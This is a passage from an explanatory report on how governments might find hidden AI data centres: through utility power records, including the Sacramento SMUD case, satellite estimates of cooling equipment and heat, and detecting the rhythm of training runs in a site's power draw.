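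Before smart meters, provincial law let municipalities search more crudely, by requesting the addresses of homes that used more than 93 kWh a day, an average of 3.9 kW. In the city of Nanaimo, 3,986 homes exceeded that in one month, according to Electricity Forum's *High power rates can mean potential grow-ops*. Police found 2,113 indoor cannabis farms in the whole province in 2010, so most of the homes on Nanaimo's list probably had no farm.

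Inspection success rates elsewhere vary widely. Parshall reports that the Spanish utility Endesa made about 428,000 inspections in 2024 and found 71,000 cases of fraud, a success rate of 17 percent, while CenterPoint in Texas confirmed theft on 50 to 60 percent of its field visits. Tip-offs and field staff can be more useful than statistical analysis. In Britain in 2013, data analysis produced 8 percent of five suppliers' theft leads, while meter readers produced 26 percent.

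### Sacramento's lists of high users

In California, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) searched its records for customers who might be growing cannabis, whether or not they were stealing electricity, and passed their details to police. Over a decade SMUD, which has about 650,000 customers, sent police more than 33,000 tips, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represented opponents of the programme in court. The threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 (an average of 9.6 kW) to 2,800 kWh in 2023 (3.8 kW).

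Some searches of this kind succeeded. In a case federal prosecutors described in 2013, SMUD investigators reported a house with unusually high consumption, and seven houses with 2,912 cannabis plants were found. CapRadio reviewed more than 40 search warrant applications from 2018 and 2019 and reports that police relied on SMUD's lists to start investigations. Bond Case Briefs' *Sacramento Municipal Utility District v. Kwan* (2024) reports that an appeal court upheld an award of about $83,000 in damages against a customer who helped divert power to a cannabis farm. These cases don't show what share of the 33,000 tips were right.

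SMUD's analysts acknowledged that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain high consumption. One analyst admitted to using 3,500 kWh in the previous month, well above the threshold. Reason reports that police who investigated high usage often found fish tanks, medical devices and cryptocurrency miners instead of cannabis.

Alfonso Nguyen, one of the plaintiffs, says in an account published by EFF that sheriff's deputies came to his home twice. The first time, one of them pushed his wheelchair aside and searched the house without a warrant. The second time, they cited information from SMUD, accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him. He had never grown any, and he uses more electricity than average because of a spinal injury.

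The plaintiffs also argued that the programme targeted Asian residents. According to EFF, the city imposed nearly $100 million in cannabis fines on property owners in two years, over 85 percent of it on owners of Asian descent. EFF also says a police official removed non-Asian names from one of SMUD's lists before passing it on. SMUD denied editing its lists to leave only Asian-sounding names.

In its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025), the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) argued that state law required it to share the data and that customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the amount of electricity they used. It added that hourly readings were too coarse to invade anyone's privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that detailed usage data can reveal when people sleep, shower or leave home.

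The court sided with the plaintiffs on the state's privacy statute. It found that regular requests for all customer information in whole zip codes, without any evidence of a crime, did not fall under the exception SMUD relied on, which covers an "ongoing investigation". Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ordered the utility to stop giving police such data unless there was an ongoing investigation. The court rejected a separate claim under the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, and its *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) cleared the city and its police chief.

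A national search for AI chips would examine every customer's records without prior suspicion, which is what the court objected to. Parshall notes that American businesses have weaker constitutional protection from searches than households do, and that inspectors could use administrative warrants. But the Sacramento case was decided under a privacy statute, so a search might still need a law that expressly allowed it.

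### Cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI sites more closely than cannabis farms do. Parshall describes several searches for them. In Chelan County, Washington, where cheap hydroelectric power attracts miners, the public utility searched partly by watching for sustained jumps in consumption. By the time it suspended new applications for such loads in March 2018, it had found 28 unauthorised operations and shut down 19 of them.

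Malaysia's national utility found 14,489 premises mining cryptocurrency with stolen power between 2020 and 2025. It monitors spikes in demand, checks for tampering, and has tested meters on local transformers. In Russia, a flat that uses more than 30 to 40 percent of its building's electricity can prompt an inspection. By August 2023, the electricity retailer in the Irkutsk region had filed 1,491 lawsuits over five years against suspected miners, and courts had ruled in its favour in 855. Two years later, it still suspected that there were more than 8,000 mining sites in the region.

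Engineers in the Russian republic of Dagestan ran a more direct test by cutting off the internet in two villages without warning. The load on the grid fell by 3.2 MW, roughly what 900 cryptocurrency mining machines use.

Even large crackdowns can miss most of the machines. Iranian officials said they had seized 240,000 machines over three years, with a combined load of about 800 MW, but estimated that another 700,000 were still running. If so, they had found about a quarter of the total.

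### Who controls the meters

In almost all these cases, the customers were stealing power or paying the wrong rate, so the utility had a financial reason to look. A hidden AI site that paid the commercial rate would be a good customer, so the utility would have no such reason. Parshall expects that a utility would find the site only if a regulator ordered the search.

The method therefore suits a government looking for private violators in its own country, where it can compel utilities to cooperate and trust their readings. If the government itself were hiding the site, foreign inspectors would need their own meters or access to the grid. Parshall limits the conclusions to domestic searches with trusted measurements and excludes power generated off the grid.

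More efficient chips will also make the search harder. Parshall calculates that newer NVIDIA hardware with the computing capacity of 16 H100s would draw 15 to 18 kW instead of 26 kW. Under the one-fifth rule, a host with an average load of just 75 kW could hide a 15 kW site, which would add many more buildings to the 235,000 inspectors already have to consider.

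## Satellite images of cooling equipment and heat

A satellite can photograph a building without the consent of its owner, utility or government, so images are useful where power records fail, such as when a state hides its own site. The cooling equipment is usually the most revealing thing in them. Chips turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, as do the power supplies, pumps and lights around them, so a site that draws 100 MW has to remove about 100 MW of heat. Its operator can choose how to remove the heat, but can reduce the amount only by computing less or buying more efficient hardware.

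Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains why much of the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors. A rack of recent NVIDIA chips, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, uses more than 100 kW, while a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly uses 10 kW. Blowing air through the room can't remove that much heat, so a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the room.

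Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers commonly release this heat into the air. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigerating machine that stands outside and has its own fans. A water-cooled chiller, usually indoors, passes the heat to a second loop of water that runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. From above, air-cooled chillers look like long boxes with many small fans, and cooling towers look like blocks with a few large ones.

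### From fans to chips

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. For example, its researchers first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres.

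Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 metres across, are good enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less.

Once the researchers have identified the type of cooling and counted the units, they calculate the site's IT power:

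IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The researchers estimate the capacity of a cooling unit from its number of fans, the fans' diameter and the floor space it takes up, using relationships they found in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then divide the total cooling capacity by a cooling overhead to get the power of the IT equipment, because the units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. The overhead therefore lies between 1 and the peak PUE. Multiplying the IT power by the peak PUE gives the facility power.

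A building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this works. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres in diameter. The model gives a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document states the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's convention, three gallons a minute remove 4.396 kW of heat, so the permit implies:

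144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent. With the assumed peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, the method gives an IT power of 175 to 210 MW and a facility power of 210 to 253 MW.

However, Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 MW of IT power per building, less than half the method's estimate. Spare towers could explain much of the gap, since data centres commonly install extra cooling so that they can keep running when some of it fails. Whatever the reason, an analyst can measure the towers' capacity almost perfectly and still overestimate the computers' power by a factor of two.

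The last step converts power into a number of chips. If a site uses H100s, each megawatt of IT power supports about 690 of them. When the chip type is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying three months before the building opened. The entry for Omaha shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption.

| Omaha building | In operation from | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
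|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 |

The third building has the same IT power as the first, but Epoch AI estimates that it has nearly three times the computing capacity. The estimate assumes that Google filled the building with newer chips, which images of the cooling towers cannot confirm.

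### How far off the estimates are

In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates matched it almost exactly. In other cases the researchers compared the model's predictions with a different figure, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This range makes the model look more accurate than it is, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference figures. The largest error was greater before the adjustment.

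Epoch AI's general margin for IT power is wider, a factor of 1.4 in 80 percent of cases. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the cooling equipment's real capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

Its worst published mistake was at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, where the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and the model gave 1.5 GW for one building. Cooling towers evaporate water, which removes far more heat per fan than blowing dry air does, so the mistake inflated the estimate. The researchers realised that 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned what the units were. A smaller overestimate would have been harder to notice.

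Other evidence can narrow the range. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, including reported figures and its own cooling and chip models. The estimates of facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. Permits for backup generators are often useful because many sites install enough generators to carry the full load. But the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup capacity, so estimates based on their permits are too low.

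The method doesn't work for every building. Amazon's standard data centre can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips without any obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI leaves this design out of its cooling model. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks use more power. For now, a search that relied on visible fans would miss these buildings, even though Amazon is one of the world's largest operators.

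### What the database covers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites, with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing. By 3 December 2026, the database had grown to 96 sites and an estimated 46 percent.

Coverage differs from a detection rate because the researchers deliberately leave out most small and older sites. They also acknowledge that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. The sites they have found average 157 MW of IT power, and many have owners who issue press releases, so coverage could rise to 90 percent without the researchers finding any site that someone had tried to hide.

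Researchers disagree about how well satellite images alone would find a hidden data centre. Epoch AI argues in an explainer that large data centres are hard to hide because of their extensive cooling systems, and that a building surrounded by giant chillers is probably a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic.

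Recognising a site in a satellite image is much easier than knowing which image to look at. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one set of images covering all of China would cost about $144 million. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites, and a search could skip deserts and mountains, but people or software would still have to examine the images.

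Satellites pass over a site many times during construction. At Omaha, land clearing began almost two and a half years before the first building opened. Images taken before the roof goes on can show how the operator plans to arrange the racks. Old images remain in archives, so an analyst who becomes suspicious of a finished building can still see how it was built.

### Sites below 10 megawatts

Smaller sites use different cooling equipment, which also makes them harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment for three sizes of site with the equipment American commercial buildings already have.

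| H100s | Heat | Typical equipment | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3%, including hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43% |

Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a group of cooling towers beside such a small building anomalous. The site would stand out because of the size of its towers, which would have to remove far more heat than an office of the same floor area produces. The percentages alone don't establish that it is anomalous. The United States has almost six million commercial buildings, most of them small, so 3 percent is well over 100,000 buildings. Tower size is a much weaker clue at 1,000 H100s,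 and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container whose cooling units look like those on an ordinary shop.

Joshua Clymer tested this with an image classifier. It found every data centre above 10 MW but missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could lie anywhere in that range.

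Four misses are also weak evidence that small sites are undetectable. If the program could find half of all small data centres, it would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. But the comparison of equipment gives a physical reason to expect that the misses were not due to chance alone.

Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. They think it may also be hard to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings by satellite, and suggest that cooling may be the main clue for doing so.

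### Ajman and Memphis

The FAS study looked at two sites whose locations were already public, so it tests how well images can check an operator's claims.

The first was a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, planned 20 halls of 5 MW each and announced on 15 October 2024 that construction had begun. A free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel appears to have neared completion only around August. FAS acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

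Khazna also pushed back its schedule, from a working site by the third quarter of 2025 to an initial phase in December 2026. An outsider could have told from the images that the first date was unrealistic. The images would have been much less useful before the announcement, since one from May 2024 shows only two fenced construction yards and some storage units.

The second site was Colossus, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built for 200,000 AI chips. FAS used Epoch AI's cooling model to estimate a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW, and compared this with a published capacity of 300 MW. This is a loose test because the range includes almost any plausible answer, and because the 300 MW was what the local utility expected to supply from the grid, while the site also had its own gas turbines. If all the chips were H100s, the site would need about 290 MW for its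 computers alone and 410 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.4.

FAS could estimate the grid supply more precisely from substations. The utility had published a picture that labelled one substation as 8 MW and a planned one as 150 MW. A third, visible in later images, was about as large as the second, so FAS inferred another 150 MW. This matched the utility's announcement almost exactly. But the inference depended on the utility's labels, and a country that wanted to hide a site would not publish them.

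Images were most useful for counting turbines. According to FAS, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 in April 2025. The company began removing some after public complaints. A satellite image from October shows 12, within the 15 that regulators had approved by then. Counting large outdoor machines doesn't require a model of fan speeds or chip types, so this result is more convincing than the power estimate.

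### What heat images add

Ordinary images show how much cooling equipment a site has, but not whether it is in use. Epoch AI estimated when the first Omaha building opened by adding about six months to the date its roof was completed. Thermal images, which record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, could replace such guesses with an observation.

SatVu, a London firm that sells thermal images to investors and governments, promotes them most actively for this purpose. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released an image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company described the image as near-real-time and said it showed which chillers and transformers were active. However, *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the image probably dates from 2023, before the camera on the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, failed.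 Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* also attributes the image to that satellite. SatVu did not estimate the mine's power use, so nobody could compare the image with the mine's actual load.

SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, reached orbit in March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported that commercial service began in June. The pixels are 3.5 metres across, so a fan like those at Omaha covers about two of them. This resolution is enough to distinguish a warm cooling tower from a cold one, but too coarse to separate the small fans on an air-cooled chiller.

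SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the images can show when a data centre starts up, often days or weeks before any announcement, and that monitoring works regardless of weather. Thick cloud blocks infrared as well as visible light, so the claim about weather can't be right. Each image covers 16 square kilometres, which is more than enough for one large site, but covering China would take about 600,000 images. The satellite is therefore much better suited to watching a known site than to searching for an unknown one.

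Early results concern whether equipment is on or off. According to SatVu's *Hot or Not* (2026), analysts at another company used HotSat-2 images and other data to confirm that one unit of a Texas gas-export terminal was running. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* describes a similar check by drone at Abilene in late 2025, which found that the cooling units of the first two buildings were warm. SynMax, which sells such monitoring, called this definitive evidence of live AI work. Warm cooling units show that something inside was using power, but a bitcoin mine would look the same. The site's builder had also already announced the opening, and a government hiding a site could keep foreign drones out of its airspace.

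### Warm roofs and waste heat

Sunlight makes thermal images harder to interpret. If the Ajman site reaches its planned 100 MW on 100,000 square metres, it will release 1,000 watts of heat per square metre, about as much as direct midday sun delivers. But fans blow most of that heat into the air, while the sun warms roofs and car parks directly, so an ordinary warehouse can look as hot as a data centre during the day.

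Warming caused by constructing a data centre can easily be confused with heat from its equipment, as a dispute over "data heat islands" shows. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite measurements of land temperature around AI data centres before and after they opened, and estimated an average rise of 2 °C. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers attribute much of the rise to replacing vegetation with buildings, which would warm the land whatever the buildings contained. Masley, one of the critics, points out that satellites measure the temperature of any exposed surface, including the roof.

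This objection is serious for detection, because if a new warehouse produces the same rise, the measurement detects construction rather than computing. A fair test would compare data centres with other new buildings of similar size on similar land.

Free images also have coarse pixels. Friedland (2025) examined a data centre in Atlanta with Landsat 8, an American satellite whose thermal pixels are 100 metres across, and found the site visibly warmer than the surrounding buildings. At that resolution, a row of chillers blends into the roofs around it. The comparison didn't include an estimate of the heat the site gave off.

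Repeated images could help. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range day and night because its chips run and need cooling constantly. A sunlit roof cools after dark, so the two should be easier to tell apart in images taken shortly before dawn than in images taken at noon. Other industries that run all night would still cause false alarms.

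### From temperature to megawatts

HotSat-2 doesn't measure heat output. Its main product, according to UP42's *SatVu*, is brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the infrared radiation that the satellite receives. To get from there to megawatts, an analyst also needs to know how much air the fans are moving. For an air-cooled chiller, the relationship is:

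heat = mass of air per second × heat capacity of air × temperature rise

Removing 1 MW of heat with air that warms by 10 °C takes about 100 kg of air a second. If the fans move twice as much air, it warms by only 5 °C. Two chillers can therefore release the same amount of heat but look quite different in a thermal image. Heat from cooling towers is even harder to estimate this way, because much of it leaves in water vapour, which carries energy without raising the temperature of the air.

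American nuclear analysts have worked on this problem for decades, because the heat from a cooling tower can indicate how much a suspected weapons plant is producing. The US government's Savannah River National Laboratory built a numerical model of fan-driven cooling towers for the agency that analyses satellite images for American intelligence. According to the laboratory's report, the model is needed to convert the temperature of the exhaust air into a rate of heat release.

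The measured temperature also needs correcting. Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2009), in *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*, found that the correction could be about 1 to 9 °C, depending on the tower and the scene. For a chiller that warms the air by 10 °C, an uncorrected error of 5 °C would throw the heat estimate off by half.

Independent tests suggest that analysts can make good estimates when they know the equipment well. In *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions* (2023), Christopher Sobecki and colleagues calculated the heat output of a tower with twelve fan units from pictures of its plume, the cloud of condensed vapour above it. Their average error was 6 to 12 percent, depending on which weather data they used. Their method was more accurate than Epoch AI's cooling model is for most sites, and it measures actual output instead of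 capacity.

An earlier test at a nuclear power station in Georgia was less precise. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* describes infrared images taken while one reactor was shutting down. The plume's highest temperature changed as the power fell. Estimates of the plume's volume, which also matter for calculating power, were typically 20 to 30 percent larger than those from simulations, and one was twice as large. To estimate volume from a satellite, analysts would need a large, stable plume, two pictures from different angles and a clear shadow.

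Plume methods also work only when a plume is visible. Cooling towers often produce none in warm, dry weather, and the air-cooled chillers at Abilene never produce one because they don't evaporate water.

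## Telling training from other computing by its power draw

A site that trains a model can draw as much power and release as much heat as one that runs finished models, but its power draw changes differently from second to second. During a large training run, the power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm, often about once a second, while at a site that serves many users it fluctuates irregularly. In a simulated data centre, a program that looks for the training rhythm detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, but its developers have not yet tested it on a real site.

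### Where the rhythm comes from

Training repeats a cycle called an iteration. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's numbers should change. The chips then exchange results before starting the next iteration. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that the calculation takes much more power than the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80 percent within milliseconds when it moves from calculation to exchange.

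In training, no chip can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished, so tens of thousands of chips pause and resume together. The site's power draw changes visibly as a result, which wouldn't happen if only one chip paused.

In inference, by contrast, chips that serve different users don't need to be synchronized. Each chip reads prompts and generates answers for many users in batches, and the software adds and removes requests at every step, so the chip's workload keeps changing. If 100 groups of chips fluctuate independently, their combined fluctuation is only about ten times that of one group, compared with 100 times if they were synchronized.

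### The simulated data centre

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, is the main attempt to detect this rhythm with a single meter for a whole site. The researchers had no power recordings from a real site, so they generated artificial five-minute ones.

The model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), where it was developed to study the stability of power grids. Each run's power draw rises and falls at a rate of 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz). The chips calculate for 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and their power draw falls by an average of 30 percent while they exchange results.

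Kimpson, Baker and Graham added a slow drift, because an overheating chip or a congested network link can change the speed of a real run for anything from seconds to hours.

One large training run uses 90 percent of the simulated site's computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models, share the rest. In the comparison recordings, inference replaces the large run and the eight small jobs continue. The program therefore has to distinguish the large run from the weak rhythms of the small jobs, because flagging any rhythm would also flag the comparison recordings.

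The researchers had to design the inference part themselves. To make the test hard, they gave it stronger fluctuations than training at the frequencies the program searches, but no steady rhythm.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

A simple test looks for one frequency at which the power fluctuates unusually strongly throughout the recording. This fails when the rhythm drifts, because its strength is spread over several frequencies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. It has four steps:

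1. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the last.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 1/16 Hz apart.
3. Give each frequency a contrast, the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the frame's median strength. A frequency of typical strength gets 0, and one that is 20 times as strong gets about 3.
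4. Choose one frequency in each frame so as to get the highest total contrast, after subtracting one point for every 1/16 Hz moved between frames.

The final score is an average:

score = (sum of contrasts − steps moved) ÷ number of frames

Here is a small example with four frames, three frequencies and invented contrasts.

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
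| 0.81 Hz | **3.0** | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.88 Hz | 0.4 | **2.8** | **2.9** | 0.3 |
| 0.94 Hz | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | **3.1** |

The bold path has a total contrast of 11.8 and moves two steps, so its score is (11.8 − 2) ÷ 4 = 2.45. The best path that stays at one frequency, 0.88 Hz, scores 1.6.

In an inference recording, the strongest frequency might be 0.5 Hz in one frame and 1.5 Hz in the next. Following it would move the path 16 steps and subtract 16 points from its score, far more than a chance peak adds. The tracker still finds a best path, but its score is low.

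The researchers scored recordings without the large training run and set the threshold so that only 1 percent of them exceeded it. In one illustration, an inference recording scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

### What the tracker found

The tracker detected every training run when the rhythm's typical drift was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96 percent of runs at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tried. The simple test detected 98 percent of runs with no drift, but only 59 percent at 0.1 Hz and 23 percent at 0.4 Hz.

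Each of these figures comes from 200 recordings with the large run and 200 without it. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent therefore means two false alarms in 200 recordings, and the true rate could easily be two or three times higher, even in this simulation.

A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so at 1 percent a single innocent site would cause about three false alarms a day. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore combined the recordings. For each one they calculated p, roughly the share of 5,000 training-free recordings that scored at least as high, and converted it into a factor:

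factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

They multiplied the factors together and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. An ordinary recording with a p of 0.5 has a factor of 0.7, so the product tends to shrink at a site without a large run. A recording that outscores all 5,000 has a p of about 0.0002 and a factor of 35. Two in a row are enough for an alarm, so a strong rhythm could trigger one within ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without the large run, this test raised three false alarms.

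### How fast the meter has to be

The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

| Readings | Averaging time | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 a second | None | Nearly all |
| 1 a second | None | 33% |
| 1 every two seconds | None | No better than chance |
| 20 a second | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 a second | 1 second | 32% |

A one-second average fails because it covers a whole cycle of a 1 Hz rhythm, so the highs and lows cancel out and every reading is about the same. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out fast fluctuations first. Without a filter, a 1.3 Hz rhythm appears in the data as 0.7 Hz, where the tracker can still detect it. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

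An hourly power reading averages over about 3,600 cycles of a 1 Hz rhythm, and a 15-minute reading averages over 900. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that training resembles a large and fairly steady industrial load at hourly resolution. Even the once-per-second Caltech readings that Parshall used to look for hidden loads would be too slow for the tracker.

Some instruments on the transmission grid are fast enough. Phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current, commonly report 30 or 60 times a second, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026). Equipment that utilities already use may therefore be able to track the power draw of a large site with its own connection to the transmission grid.

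Cooling readings can't show the rhythm because water stores heat. If chips drawing 100 MW reduce their draw by 30 percent for a third of a second, they release about 10 megajoules less heat, which leaves 500 tonnes of cooling water about 0.005 °C cooler. The effects of many cycles also mix in the pipes and pumps before the water reaches the chillers. A thermal satellite image captures only one moment, and the next image may be hours or days later.

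### Sensors closer to the chips

A sensor closer to the chip can pick up details that are lost in a site's total power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other activities, including idling. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before.

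A single chip doesn't exchange results with other chips, so its power draw lacks the rhythm that the tracker detects. The clearest sign of training is instead a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights, because memory speed limits this step and the chip calculates less. The classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the readings, or about 39,000 a second, but that is still nearly 20,000 times the minimum rate for the site meter.

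Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguished training from other computing with 98.2 percent accuracy. They used the counters built into NVIDIA chips, which measure power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic, and recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200.

The counters supplied only one reading a second, which is too few for a site meter to tell training from other computing. The classifier could still do so because it compared nine different signals and didn't depend on the rhythm of the power draw. Training a model on a piece of text also takes about three times as much computing as running the model on it, which affects several of the signals at once.

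| Study | Sensor | Readings a second | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | Power meter for the whole site | At least 2 | The site's power supply |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on a chip's power cable | 10 million | The inside of the server |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters in the chip | 1 | Trustworthy data from the operator's chips |

The site meter needs the least cooperation. A site with 100,000 chips would need only one or a few meters, while measuring each chip would take 100,000 probes. Gargiulo and Kulp expect inspectors would probably have to monitor them continuously on site. The built-in counters need no extra sensors, but the operator's software reads them. Rahman and Tajdari's result therefore holds only if the hardware prevents tampering and signs the data, so that the verifier knows where it came from.

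The headline percentages measure different things. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, so it depends on the mix of recordings in the test. Kimpson, Baker and Graham use detection and false-alarm rates. By those measures, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9 percent of training with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, three times the rate in the simulation. Disguising training lowered detection in all three studies, but it can require much extra computing.

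A classifier may also fail on ordinary work that is missing from the examples it learned from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from an H200. One version labelled every recording of the chip processing prompts as training, while the other mislabelled only 2.4 percent of them that way.

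Kimpson proposes recording the work the operator has declared and flagging anything that looks different. The method needs no examples of training, and it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training in the test. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. The test included less than half an hour of generating answers, so the false-alarm rate during that work could be as high as six an hour.

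An alarm from this method means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When the chip ran programs unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time. The method needs good reference recordings. With a reference from a single day, it wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same declared work on other days.

### Whether real sites match the simulation

Ko and Zhu took the settings for their training model from published measurements, but they acknowledge that none are public for the newest generation of data centres. Some published records show the basic pattern. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) presents real training loads with three shapes: short dips, bursts separated by brief idle periods, and a sustained square wave.

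*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes substantial power swings across a whole data centre when most of its chips work on one training run.

The best evidence that a workload's power cycle can still be detected on the grid comes from Dominion, the utility that serves northern Virginia. In their review, Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that about a year of Dominion's grid measurements showed a data centre load cycling at around 0.40 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds. The workload caused the cycle, though analysts first mistook it for a stability problem. The review does not establish that the workload was training.

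That cycle is slower than those of the large runs in the simulation, but still within the tracker's search range. The length of an iteration depends on the model's size, how much data the chips process per iteration, and the hardware. The tracker's lower limit of 0.3 Hz corresponds to about 3.3 seconds, so it could miss a run with longer iterations even if the operator made no effort to hide it. Its developers say they could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames.

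The inference part of the simulation, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham have not compared with real recordings, has less support. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3 percent of the planned power unused, because the chips reached their peaks together, while inference left about 21 percent. This fits the assumption that the power draw of inference servers doesn't rise and fall together, but it doesn't rule out weaker rhythms.

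The measurements therefore make it likely that large training runs have a detectable rhythm in their power draw. They don't support the 96 percent figure, which also depends on how much power use fluctuates during real inference and how often real runs fall within the search range.

### Operators already smooth the swings

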